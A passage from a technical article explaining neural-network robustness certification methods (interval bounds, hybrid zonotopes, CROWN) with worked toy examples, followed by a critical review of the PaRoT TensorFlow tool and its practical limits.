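- z₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.3].
- m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 1.1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.6.

The lower limit is negative, so IBP fails to certify an input on which the true margin never falls below 0.1.

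The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are exact, but the subtraction introduces an error by combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. Within the perturbation set, h₁ is 0.7 only at (0.4, 0.3), where h₂ is 0.1, and h₂ is 0.3 only at (0.6, 0.3), where h₁ is 0.9. To get both extremes at once, the input would have to be (0.5, 0.2), which is outside the set. A box doesn't represent the dependence of h₁ and h₂ on the same two inputs, so it includes every combination of their values.

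The same thing happens when a network computes a separate score for each class. Suppose the toy network's last layer gave the correct class the score 2h₁ − h₂ and the other class h₁ + 0.5. The margin would be the same as before, but the separate intervals for the scores are [1.1, 2.2] and [1.2, 1.6], and subtracting them gives a lower bound on the margin of 1.1 − 1.6 = −0.5. Gowal and colleagues avoid this extra loss by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction before computing any bounds, which restores the lower bound of −0.1 in this example. The merging happens only in the bound calculation, so the model doesn't change.

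### Zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes

A zonotope does record how values vary together. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The toy network's inputs become

$$x_1 = 0.5 + 0.1v_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.4 + 0.1v_2$$

and the first affine layer simply adds and subtracts the coefficients:

$$z_1 = 0.9 + 0.1v_1 + 0.1v_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.1 + 0.1v_1 - 0.1v_2$$

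This step is exact. The range of a single value is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For z₂ this gives 0.1 ± 0.2, the same interval as before.

The rule for ReLU depends on the lower and upper limits, l and u, of its input z. If l is at least zero, the output equals z. If u is at most zero, the output is zero. If l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU bends between l and u, so no single line fits it, and the rule encloses the graph in a parallelogram.

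The top edge is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It has slope and equation

$$\mu = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad y = \mu(z - l)$$

ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this chord. The gap between them is largest at the bend, z = 0, where ReLU is zero and the height of the chord is

$$e = -\mu l = \frac{-lu}{u-l}$$

Lowering the chord by e gives the bottom edge, y = μz. This line never rises above ReLU, because μ lies between 0 and 1. So the output is always within e/2 of the line halfway between the two edges, and a new error term w, again between −1 and 1, can account for the difference:

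$$h = \mu z + \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2}\,w$$

In the toy network, only the second ReLU has a bend inside its interval. With l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the slope is 0.75 and the height is 0.03/0.4 = 0.075. So

$$h_2 = 0.75z_2 + 0.0375 + 0.0375w = 0.1125 + 0.075v_1 - 0.075v_2 + 0.0375w$$

and, since h₁ = z₁,

$$m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 = 0.2875 + 0.025v_1 + 0.175v_2 - 0.0375w$$

The coefficients of v₁ nearly cancel because raising x₁ raises both h₁ and h₂. The absolute coefficients add up to 0.2375, so the margin lies in [0.05, 0.525] and the input is certified.

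Other activations work in the same way. For a convex function f, the chord's slope is μ = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l), and the gap is largest at the point x* where the graph has that same slope. The height is the chord minus the function there:

$$e = f(l) + \mu(x^* - l) - f(x^*)$$

For the exponential function on [0, 1], μ ≈ 1.718, x* = ln μ ≈ 0.541 and e ≈ 0.212. Ayers and colleagues used a similar method to generalise DeepZ's approach, looking for the parallelogram of least area around each activation function.

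A pure zonotope gains a new error term at every ReLU that has a bend inside its interval, so the list of coefficients grows as the calculation moves through the network. A hybrid zonotope keeps the list at a fixed length. It has a centre c, a matrix E of coefficients for the shared terms v, and a vector b with one independent error for each value:

$$\{\,c + Ev + \mathrm{diag}(b)\,w \;:\; |v_i| \le 1,\ |w_j| \le 1\,\}$$

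An affine layer maps the centre c to Wc + d, the coefficients E to WE and the independent error b to |W|b. For each ReLU whose input interval has zero in its interior, the new centre is μc + e/2, the new coefficients are μE and the new independent error is μb + e/2. Errors from the ReLUs are therefore added to b, which later layers propagate as in the box method. Because the toy network has only one hidden layer, the hybrid zonotope gives the same bounds as a pure zonotope.

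A box is a hybrid zonotope without the matrix E, so the input perturbation can be stored in either b or E, and the choice affects the bounds. If the toy network's inputs have their ±0.1 in b, the hybrid zonotope's rules give a margin of [−0.1, 0.675], which is worse than IBP. This is because the parallelogram for ReLU includes negative outputs, which IBP's rule excludes, and without shared terms in E nothing offsets this. When using a hybrid zonotope, it therefore helps to check that the tool puts the input's variation in E.

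### Linear relaxation and CROWN

The upper and lower edges of the zonotope's parallelogram have to be parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which drops this restriction. CROWN puts one line above each activation and another below it, and the two can have different slopes.

For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper line is the same chord as before. The lower line can be y = az for any a from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues choose a to minimize the area between this line and the ReLU. That area is

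$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a\,l^2 + (1-a)\,u^2\big)$$

which is smallest at one end of the range: a = 1 if u is at least |l|, and a = 0 otherwise.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find a lower limit for the margin, it replaces each activation with one of its two lines. It uses the lower line when the activation's coefficient is positive, because a smaller activation then means a smaller margin, and the upper line when the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the inputs are left.

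In the toy network, h₂ has the coefficient −1, so the lower limit uses its upper line, h₂ ≤ 0.75z₂ + 0.075:

$$m \ge z_1 - 0.75z_2 - 0.575 = 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.575$$

The minimum of a linear function over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is its value at the center minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The linear function here equals 0.25 at the original input, (0.5, 0.4), and the sum of its absolute coefficients is 2. With ε = 0.1, its minimum is therefore 0.25 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.05.

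For the upper limit, the lower line applies. Since 0.3 is greater than 0.1, a = 1 and h₂ ≥ z₂, so

$$m \le z_1 - z_2 - 0.5 = 2x_2 - 0.5 \le 0.5$$

This is the true maximum. With the parallelogram's bottom edge, a = 0.75, the upper limit would be 0.525, the same as for the hybrid zonotope.

| Method | Lower limit of the margin | Upper limit | Loss at the lower limit | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
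| Box (IBP) | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.744 | no |
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.668 | yes |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.668 | yes |
| True range | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.644 | |

The remaining gap at the lower end comes from the chord. At (0.4, 0.3), the input where CROWN's linear function is lowest, the actual h₂ is 0.1, but the chord allows 0.15. Treating the on and off cases of the second ReLU separately would close the gap, but such case splits make exact search slow.

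Fast-Lin, the method CROWN extends, uses parallel lines. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing the slope freely by finding the largest ε each method could certify. On average, CROWN's ℓ∞ radius was 21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. CROWN took about twice as long, at 3.6 seconds per image instead of 1.5 on MNIST and 17 instead of 9 on CIFAR-10, on a single CPU core.

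CROWN also covers S-shaped activations such as sigmoid and tanh, which are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the curve is concave over the whole interval, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line is the chord between the endpoints. If it is convex, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent. If the interval includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it to the right of zero, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it to the left of zero. A binary search can find these tangent points. Zhang and colleagues report that these activations add only about 20% to the computing time.

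Only the last step, minimizing a linear function, depends on the perturbation set. Other norms have a similar formula. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the PyTorch tool auto_LiRPA, replaces the ball with a set of sentences in which a few words may be swapped for synonyms. It finds the worst sentence by dynamic programming, going through the words in order and keeping the lowest total for each number of swaps so far.

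### Forward, backward and hybrid propagation

Linear bounds can also be computed in forward mode, where every value in the network gets a lower and an upper linear function of the original inputs, and each operation computes these functions from those of its own inputs. Zonotopes are also computed forwards. Backward mode, which CROWN uses, starts at the output and carries coefficients towards the inputs.

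With one hidden layer the direction makes no difference, so a deeper example is necessary. Xu and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, the first between −2 and 2 and the second between −1 and 3, and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each:

$$\begin{aligned} p_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), & p_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1 + 4x_2) \\ q_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(4p_1 - 2p_2), & q_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2p_1 + p_2) \end{aligned}$$

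The output is y = −2q₁ + q₂. Every lower line has slope zero wherever a ReLU has a bend inside its interval. The true range in the last row comes from checking the linear pieces by hand.

| Method | Lower limit of y | Upper limit of y |
|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

Forward mode's lower bound is no tighter than the box's because forward mode bounds q₁ and q₂ separately before combining them. Its bound for q₁ assumes that p₁ is as large as possible, and its bound for q₂ assumes that p₁ is zero. Backward mode replaces q₁ with its upper line and adds up the terms in p₁, which gives −3.5p₁ + 2p₁ = −1.5p₁. It chooses a line for p₁ only after this step, so it makes one assumption about p₁ instead of two contradictory ones.

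Backward mode also handles branches by adding up coefficients in this way. If several operations use the same value, the algorithm processes all of them and sums their coefficients before continuing backward from that value. Xu and colleagues prove that this gives sound bounds on any computation graph without loops, provided the rule for each operation is sound.

The example shows that CROWN's choice of slope isn't always best. The area rule would give p₂ a lower line with slope 1, since its input ranges from −10 to 18. With that line and everything else unchanged, the backward lower limit is −66, which is worse than the box. In the toy network, however, slope 1 gave the exact upper limit, while slope 0 would have given 0.6. Minimizing the area is a heuristic for a single neuron and doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses it. According to Xu and colleagues, linear bounds with slope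 0 everywhere are provably tighter than those from IBP. All these limits are sound, so when time allows, one can compute several and keep the tightest.

Backward mode needs l and u, the limits of a ReLU's input, before it can draw the lines for that ReLU. These limits are bounds on the output of a smaller network that ends just before the ReLU. The original CROWN finds them with a backward calculation for every neuron in every layer. The common shortcut gets l and u for the inner layers from IBP and runs a single backward calculation from the output. Xu and colleagues call this hybrid IBP+Backward, and it generalises the earlier CROWN-IBP.

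In the toy network, the hybrid gives the same bounds as CROWN, [0.05, 0.5], because the intervals for z₁ and z₂ were already exact. In the deeper example, it also matches backward mode, at [−42, 24.3]. In networks with many layers, the inner boxes become wide, so the hybrid's bounds are usually looser than those of full CROWN.

### Time and memory

The computation these methods need depends on how many numbers they keep for each neuron. IBP keeps two, so it takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. Forward mode keeps a coefficient for every input that may change. The hybrid keeps one for every output, or one per class in a classifier. Full CROWN needs a backward calculation for each neuron whose limits it has to find. The last two columns of the table apply Xu and colleagues' growth rates, without constant factors, to the medium-sized network in Gowal and colleagues'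 experiments, which has about 47,000 hidden units.

| Method | Time grows with | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Same network with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | one ordinary pass | 1 | 1 |
| IBP+Backward | passes × classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Forward | passes × inputs | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Full CROWN | passes × neurons | 47,000 | 48,000 |

Depth affects full CROWN more than the other methods. In a network with m layers of n neurons, computing the bounds for layer k takes k multiplications of n × n matrices, each needing about n³ operations. The total time over all layers is therefore proportional to m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues also find. Doubling the number of layers quadruples the time for full CROWN but only doubles it for IBP and the hybrid.

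Zonotopes with one shared error term per input take about as much computation as forward mode. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ took an average of 133 seconds per input on a network with 88,500 hidden units. That is acceptable for checking a few hundred test images but far too slow for training, which requires bounds for every example in every epoch (pass through the data).

For training, then, the realistic choices are IBP and the hybrid. Xu and colleagues measured both on four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. These are their figures for CNN-7, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 images:

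| Training method | Seconds per epoch | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9 | 4.4 GB |
| IBP | 22.2 | 7.1 GB |
| IBP+Backward | 56.1 | 20.5 GB |
| IBP+Backward with loss fusion | 33.4 | 10.3 GB |

Xu and colleagues introduced loss fusion, shown in the last row. It makes the loss the output of the graph, so the backward calculation starts from a single number instead of one per class. The calculation time no longer grows in proportion to the number of classes.

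Memory is often the tighter constraint. Without loss fusion, two of the four networks that Xu and colleagues tried ran out of memory on CIFAR-10, and all four did on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With loss fusion, all of them fitted, and training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.0 to 3.1 times for IBP. Loss fusion is probably unnecessary for a small network with ten classes, but it is close to a requirement for bounds tighter than IBP's when there are hundreds of classes.

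### Why an ordinarily trained deep network gets useless bounds

IBP computes the new radius as r′ = |W|r, which drops the signs of the weights. In a real network, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, which keeps the values at a moderate size from layer to layer. The terms in |W|r are never negative, so they can't cancel, and the radius grows with every layer.

ReLU layers with n inputs are often initialised with weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. The absolute values of the weights into one neuron then add up to about 1.13√n, and the linear step multiplies the average radius of the bounds by this sum. The ReLU that follows roughly halves the average radius, so each further layer multiplies it by about 0.56√n, or 5.6 for a layer 100 neurons wide.

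Ayers and colleagues' experiments include a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. In a similar network with untrained weights, ε = 0.1 on each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels becomes a radius of about 3.2 after the first affine layer. Each of the next five affine layers multiplies the radius by 5.6, so the class scores end up with a radius of about 18,000. A random change of ±0.1 to every pixel would move those scores by about 0.14. An attacker could move them further, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Ordinary training changes the weights, but its loss does not penalize a large radius.

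Linear relaxation handles cancellation much better because it keeps the signs of the weights. But the lines it uses to bound each ReLU depend on l and u, the limits on that ReLU's input. If the input ranges from −r to r, the chord can be as much as r/2 above the ReLU. Wide limits in one layer therefore loosen the lines there, which widens the limits in the next layer. In the hybrid, where l and u come from IBP, this loosening starts early.

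Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. Ayers and colleagues used ordinary training for six architectures on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all twelve networks had a verified error of 100%, even though ε on CIFAR-10 was only 0.007, less than 2/255. Zhang and colleagues did certify nonzero radii with full CROWN, on networks that had apparently been trained for accuracy alone. But on their seven-layer CIFAR-10 network the average certified radius was 0.0017, about a nineteenth of the usual 8/255, and this was against one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is easier than ruling out all nine. On MNIST, the average radius was 0.026 for a three-layer network and 0.010 for a four-layer one of the same width. Some of that drop may be a real difference in robustness, but looser bounds probably explain much of it.

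Results for language models are more mixed. Xu and colleagues took two ordinarily trained sentiment classifiers, an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word) and a Transformer, and allowed one word to change to a synonym. Clean accuracy was 84.9% for the LSTM and 82.0% for the Transformer. IBP certified only 0.6% of test sentences for each model. Linear bounds certified none for the LSTM, but forward bounds for the inner layers with a backward calculation at the end certified 65.0% for the Transformer. The LSTM applies the same layer once for every word, so when computing bounds it is as deep as the sentence is long, which may be why it did so much worse.

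How loose the bounds are depends on the network's weights, which training can change, so a verified error near 100% on an ordinary network is a poor guide to how tight the bounds could become. When Xu and colleagues trained the same LSTM architecture on IBP bounds, the share of sentences that IBP certified rose from 0.6% to 78.2%, while clean accuracy fell by less than four points, to 81.3%.

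## Wrapping an existing TensorFlow model with PaRoT

PaRoT (Practical Robust Training) automatically builds the calculation of guaranteed bounds from a TensorFlow model's own graph, so users who want to train on those bounds don't have to write the calculation by hand and update it whenever the model changes. Ayers and colleagues presented it in 2020 at NASA Formal Methods, a symposium on mathematical methods for proving that systems behave correctly. Ayers worked at Cambridge University and his three co-authors at Five AI, a British company that was developing software for self-driving cars.

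Five wanted to try robust training on the networks in that software without rewriting them for DiffAI, the closest existing tool. Mirman and colleagues' code for *DiffAI* lets a shape that encloses many tensors replace an ordinary tensor, but only in models built from DiffAI's own layers. DiffAI also requires PyTorch, so a TensorFlow team would have to change frameworks.

### From the model's graph to a graph of bounds

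PaRoT adds operations to a TensorFlow graph to compute bounds, similar to the way TensorFlow follows the graph and adds operations to compute gradients. The user specifies an input tensor x and an output tensor z, and the operations PaRoT adds compute a set containing every value z can take.

PaRoT first works backwards from z to collect every tensor that depends on x and that z depends on. This subgraph excludes the weights, which don't depend on x, and the loss, which z doesn't depend on. PaRoT needs no rules for the operations that compute tensors outside the subgraph.

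It then works forwards from x, with a dictionary that maps tensors to sets and a list of tensors still to process. At the start, the dictionary contains only x, with its perturbation set, and the list contains only x. Ayers and colleagues repeat these steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a tensor off the list and look up the operations that use it.
2. Skip any operation that has an input in the subgraph with no dictionary entry yet. It will come up again once that input is ready.
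3. For each remaining operation, apply the rule for its type. Inputs from outside the subgraph, such as weights, go in as ordinary tensors.
4. Store the resulting set in the dictionary and put the operation's output on the list.

The dictionary entry for z is then the result.

Suppose the toy network computes its two hidden units in separate branches. If PaRoT always takes the most recent tensor off the list, the steps are:

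| Tensor taken off the list | Operation that uses it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x | two matrix multiplications | sets for z₁ and z₂ |
| z₂ | ReLU | set for h₂ |
| h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | skipped, because h₁ has no set yet |
| z₁ | ReLU | set for h₁ |
| h₁ | h₁ − h₂ | set for the difference |
| h₁ − h₂ | subtraction of 0.5 | set for the margin m |

The published algorithm doesn't check whether it has already transformed an operation. If z₁ and z₂ went straight into the subtraction, both would have sets before the algorithm took either one off the list. It would then transform the subtraction and everything after it twice. The bounds would still be correct, but a network with many such branches could waste a lot of computation. Adding the check to a reimplementation would avoid this.

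For a matrix multiplication on a hybrid zonotope, PaRoT adds three multiplications, one for each part of the zonotope. All three use the model's own weight tensor, not a copy. A loss computed from the bounds therefore has gradients with respect to those weights, so an ordinary optimizer step updates them. After training, the user saves the weights as usual and runs the model without the added operations.

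### Merging branches and handling shapes

The rules are more complicated when an operation has several inputs. To add two boxes, PaRoT adds their centres and their radii. To add two zonotopes, it must also determine whether their error terms come from the same source.

In the toy network, both branches start from the same input:

$$z_1 = 0.9 + 0.1v_1 + 0.1v_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.1 + 0.1v_1 - 0.1v_2$$

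The error terms v₁ and v₂ are the same in both expressions, so PaRoT can add their coefficients. The sum is 1.0 + 0.2v₁, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. This range is exact because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. If PaRoT treated the error terms in the two expressions as unrelated, it would keep all four and get [0.6, 1.4], which is sound but twice as wide.

Treating independent error terms as if they were the same term makes the bounds unsound. Suppose a network adds readings from two sensors, 0.5 + 0.1v and 0.5 − 0.1w, where v and w vary independently between −1 and 1. If the coefficients are added as though v and w were the same term, the result is exactly 1.0, but the true sum can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. PaRoT avoids this for sets with different origins by placing their coefficient matrices side by side, so each error term keeps its own column.

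The independent errors in a hybrid zonotope always add up and can't cancel, even when two branches inherited them from the same ReLU. This makes the bounds looser than necessary when a network splits and merges after its first few layers. You can move these errors into the coefficient matrix before a split, but each one then needs its own column.

Some operations don't need a set. Shape, for example, returns a tensor's dimensions, which a model may use to flatten an image into a vector. The dimensions don't depend on the pixel values, so the rule for Shape returns None. PaRoT then passes the original output of Shape to the operations that follow.

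A rule can safely return None only if the operation's output doesn't depend on the perturbed values. Otherwise, PaRoT would use the output for the clean input throughout the perturbation set. The bounds could then exclude outputs that occur, and no error message would appear.

PaRoT supports GreaterEqual, which compares two tensors. But its hybrid zonotope rule for Select, which chooses between two tensors according to a condition, doesn't accept a set as the condition. Ayers and colleagues don't explain what happens when the condition depends on the perturbed input. A user whose model contains such a condition should read the rules for GreaterEqual and Select in the code before relying on the bounds.

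### The training code

This is Ayers and colleagues' training example, with the variables renamed:

```python
from parot.domains import Box

x_set = Box.ofBall(x, eps)
y_set = x_set.transform(outputs=[scores])
worst = y_set.getAdversary(labels)

loss = loss_fn(labels, scores) + lam * loss_fn(labels, worst)
train_op = optimizer.minimize(loss)
```

`Box.ofBall` sets both the property (an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε) and the domain, which is the type of shape PaRoT passes through the network. If the graph rescales the image, x can be the tensor before rescaling, so ε stays in the original pixel units. `transform` runs the graph algorithm. It needs only the input and output tensors, so the model can be defined in another file or loaded from a saved graph.

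`getAdversary` turns the output set into a single worst-case output. PaRoT draws a box around the set and picks the corner furthest from the correct answer. The combined loss is

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, L(v, y) + \xi(\theta)$$

where v is that corner, λ is the weight on the robust part and ξ is an optional regularization term. Ayers and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their comparison with DiffAI. The loss is ordinary TensorFlow code, so a user can also change λ during training.

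The paper's formula measures "furthest" as Euclidean distance from the target. This makes sense for outputs such as positions. It also works for class probabilities if the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, because the furthest corner then has the lowest probability for the correct class and the highest for every other class. It can fail for raw scores, which aren't limited to between 0 and 1.

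In the toy network with separate class scores, for example, the box is [1.1, 2.2] for the correct class and [1.2, 1.6] for the other. The formula chooses the corner furthest from (1, 0), which is (2.2, 1.6). The loss there is 0.437, lower than the clean loss of 0.554. The highest loss is 0.974, at (1.1, 1.6). PaRoT's code may choose this corner even though the formula doesn't. This is quick to check. For raw scores, `getAdversary` should return the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for each of the others.

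Drawing a box around the output also discards some of the information in a hybrid zonotope. In the toy network, the hybrid zonotope limits the correct class's score to [1.25, 2.125] and the other score to [1.2, 1.6]. The box's worst corner has a margin of 1.25 − 1.6 = −0.35 and a loss of 0.883. But the margin computed directly from the hybrid zonotope is at least 0.05, so the loss is at most 0.668.

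A user can avoid this without changing the model. `transform` accepts any output tensor, so the training script can subtract the scores and pass the resulting margins as the output. The robust part of the loss then uses the lower bounds of the margins instead of `getAdversary`. This doesn't help with the box domain, which loses the relationship between the scores before the subtraction.

### Built-in and custom properties

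PaRoT has four built-in properties, each describing a different set of changes to an image:

- **Ball** allows every pixel value to change independently by up to ε. It needs one column of coefficients for each value, or 784 for an MNIST image.
- **Brightness** adds the same amount to every pixel and needs only one column.
- **Channels** adds a separate amount to each colour channel, which can represent a colour cast. An RGB image needs three columns.
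- **Fourier** adds smooth waves that run across the image in different directions.

The domain matters here. A box can't record that all pixels change together, so the smallest box containing every brightness change is the full ball. A zonotope represents brightness changes exactly. For the toy network with ε = 0.1, the inputs are

$$x_1 = 0.5 + 0.1v, \qquad x_2 = 0.4 + 0.1v$$

and x₁ − x₂ is always 0.1. The second ReLU never switches off, so its rule adds no error, and the margin is 0.3 + 0.2v. Its range, [0.1, 0.5], is the true range for this property. With the box domain, the lower limit is −0.1 and the input goes unproved.

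For a team mainly concerned with changing light, brightness is a better choice than the ball. It matches that concern, and because it has only one column of coefficients, hybrid zonotopes require much less computation. However, a network certified for brightness may still be vulnerable to small, independent changes to pixels.

Each Fourier wave is a sine or cosine pattern. For an image of height H and width W, its value at row i and column j is

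$$\kappa\big(2\pi\,(n\,i/H + m\,j/W)\big)$$

where κ is sin or cos, n runs from −N to N, and m runs from −M to M. Small values of N and M allow only slow changes across the image. Ayers and colleagues wanted to use them to represent markings or distortions on a physical traffic light.

The formula gives 2(2N + 1)(2M + 1) columns, or 50 for N = M = 2. If each wave can vary by ε, a pixel can change by much more than ε. In the top-left pixel, where i and j are zero, all 25 cosine waves equal 1, so they can change it by 25ε. An ε of 0.01 allows a change of 0.25, so Fourier radii are hard to compare with ball radii.

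Ayers and colleagues tested the Fourier property on MNIST with a convolutional network. After ordinary training, the network labelled an attacked "2" as a "3". After 200 epochs of robust training on hybrid zonotopes, with ε = 0.01, it labelled the same image correctly. They report only this one image, so the experiment shows that the property works in training but doesn't measure how much robustness it adds.

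For a custom property, the user has to build a starting set that contains every change of interest. With a zonotope, the user writes a column for each way the image can change. A shadow over the lower half, for example, needs one column that is 1 for the pixels in that half and 0 elsewhere. Rotation is harder because pixel values don't change in proportion to the angle. The user can approximate the change with a straight line and add independent error terms large enough to cover the difference.

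Networks that output a number instead of a class need a different output test. PaRoT's users can require that no allowed change to the input moves the output by more than some δ. This is guaranteed if the entire output set lies within δ of the clean output.

### Which networks it supports

In their first abstract, Ayers and colleagues wrote that PaRoT could train "arbitrary DNNs" (deep neural networks) without rewriting the model. In the third version and the conference proceedings, they changed this to "existing DNNs". Their summary on Five's website still has the earlier wording.

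The graph algorithm does handle almost any arrangement of operations, but only if PaRoT has a rule for each one. Ayers and colleagues list 30 TensorFlow operations, of which the box domain supports 21 and the hybrid zonotope 29:

| Operations | Box | Hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication and 2D convolution | yes | yes, with ordinary tensors as weights |
| ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | yes | yes |
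| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | yes | yes |
| Max pooling | yes | only Keras pooling with 2 × 2 windows |
| Joining tensors (ConcatV2) | yes | only with an ordinary tensor |
| Exponential, logarithms, absolute value, elementwise maximum and minimum, sum, mean, Select | no | yes |
| Stacking tensors (Pack) | yes | no |
| Batch normalisation, tanh, average pooling, padding | no | no |

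Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. For example, the exponential function never decreases, so a box rule only has to apply it to both limits. The entry for joining tensors may be out of date, because Ayers and colleagues report results for training their Skip network with hybrid zonotopes, and Skip concatenates two convolutional branches that both depend on the image.

The lack of batch normalisation matters most, because many standard image networks use it. During prediction, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean μ from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. With the stored variance σ² and a small constant τ that prevents division by zero, define

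$$s = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau}}$$

The missing hybrid zonotope rule would then be

$$c' = s(c - \mu) + \beta, \qquad b' = |s|\,b, \qquad E' = sE$$

where c is the centre, b the independent errors and E the coefficients of the shared errors. A user could add this rule and leave the model as it is. During training, however, batch normalisation normally computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so they also change when an attacker changes the images. The rule is sound only if they are constant. For retraining, the simplest solution is to freeze the stored values.

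These limits rule out many well-known models. ResNet-50 needs batch normalisation and padding whichever domain is used, and its first pooling layer has 3 × 3 windows, which the hybrid zonotope doesn't support. An LSTM needs tanh. Transformers multiply tensors that both depend on the model's input, but PaRoT's matrix multiplication accepts a hybrid zonotope only as its first argument. Ayers and colleagues' claim that PaRoT supports the vast majority of operations in most large models is therefore too strong, even for 2020.

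VGG-16, an older image network, has only convolutions, ReLUs, 2 × 2 max pooling and dense layers, followed by a softmax. PaRoT lists all of these for both the box and hybrid zonotope domains. But a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the first layer of VGG-16 outputs about 3.2 million. With the ball property, the hybrid zonotope would store a coefficient for every pair of input and output values, or about 1.9 terabytes for one image. A box needs only two numbers per value. The practical choices in PaRoT for large images are therefore the box domain or a property with few columns.

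### Retraining a saved network and a traffic-light detector

Ayers and colleagues tested PaRoT on a saved model, as a new user might. They trained a small MNIST network, with two convolutional and two dense layers, for 200 epochs on the ordinary loss and saved it to a TensorFlow checkpoint. Then they loaded the graph from the checkpoint, added a robust loss using the box domain, and trained for another 100 epochs. They didn't have to redefine the model or list its operations.

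| Network | Clean error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.70% | 2.30% | 100.00% |
| Retrained | 2.88% | 1.47% | 14.80% |

Verified error fell by 85.2 points, while clean error rose by 1.18 points. If both measurements used the same images, the retrained network's true worst-case error is between 2.88% and 14.80%. Ayers and colleagues don't give ε or λ for this experiment, but 0.1 is a reasonable guess for both, since they used that value when they compared PaRoT with DiffAI on MNIST.

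The PGD error of 1.47% is below the clean error of 2.88%, so it might come from different images or count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. In the second case, the total error under attack would be the sum of the two, 4.35%, compared with 4.00% for the original network, so retraining would not have reduced it. Ayers and colleagues' conclusion that retraining significantly improves the PGD result is therefore unsupported. The improvement in verified error doesn't depend on the attack, so this problem doesn't affect it.

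It is less clear whether starting from trained weights helped. The same type of network, trained with a box loss from the start for 100 epochs, had 2.0% clean error and 12.8% verified error. Both are slightly lower than the retrained network's errors, although the settings and test images may have differed. The main benefit of retraining here was probably convenience.

Five's engineers had also built a network to detect traffic lights. It takes a crop from a camera image and outputs each light's position and state, using seven convolutional and two max-pooling layers. Ayers and colleagues trained it further with all four properties, changing only the loss in the existing training script. They also used PaRoT to find a subtly altered image on which the network failed.

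This shows that PaRoT can work on a model not designed for it. But Ayers and colleagues report no clean, attack or verified error for the detector, so readers can't tell whether training made it more robust. They also toned down the claim in their abstract. The early version mentions "training a robust traffic light detection network", while the published version refers only to PaRoT's "testing capabilities" on such a network.

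### Using PaRoT with current TensorFlow

Five released PaRoT under the MIT licence, so anyone can modify and reuse it. The last stored copy of Ayers and colleagues' GitHub repository had two commits and no releases. Bosch agreed to buy Five in April 2022, as AP reported in *Germany's Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five* (2022). By then, Five was focusing on a cloud platform for developing and testing self-driving software. New users will probably have to maintain PaRoT themselves.

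The README explains how to install PaRoT from a local copy and run a five-layer MNIST example, but doesn't specify a TensorFlow version. The code in the paper follows the style of TensorFlow 1, where a program builds the whole graph before running it. TensorFlow 2 runs each operation immediately by default, so PaRoT has no graph to read unless the user creates one.

The old style is still available through a compatibility module, `tf.compat.v1`, but TensorFlow's migration guide describes this module as an aid for moving old code, not as part of the TensorFlow 2 interface. Some operations have also changed. In TensorFlow 2, the plus sign usually creates an operation called AddV2, but PaRoT's list includes Add and not AddV2. A model with skip connections could therefore fail even though PaRoT can add two sets.

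Keras 3, the current version of TensorFlow's high-level library, causes further problems because it has removed its own `compat.v1` functions. Sreepathihalli (2023), in *Migrating Keras 2 code to multi-backend Keras 3*, describes moving a TensorFlow-only model as generally very easy, but this applies to ordinary model code. A user who reported a bug in the *Tensorflow.js Converter* found that TensorFlow 2.16.1 requires Keras 3. Setting the environment variable `TF_USE_LEGACY_KERAS=1` avoided that bug by switching back to the older Keras. This setting may also help with PaRoT, but it doesn't restore the TensorFlow 1 graph.

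For a model that already runs on TensorFlow 1, the easiest option is to keep the old software in a separate environment. The last TensorFlow 1 release, 1.15, needs Python 3.7 or earlier, and its official GPU builds use a version of CUDA that predates Nvidia's 2020 cards. This setup works for a small network on a CPU or an old GPU, but not for a long training run on current hardware.

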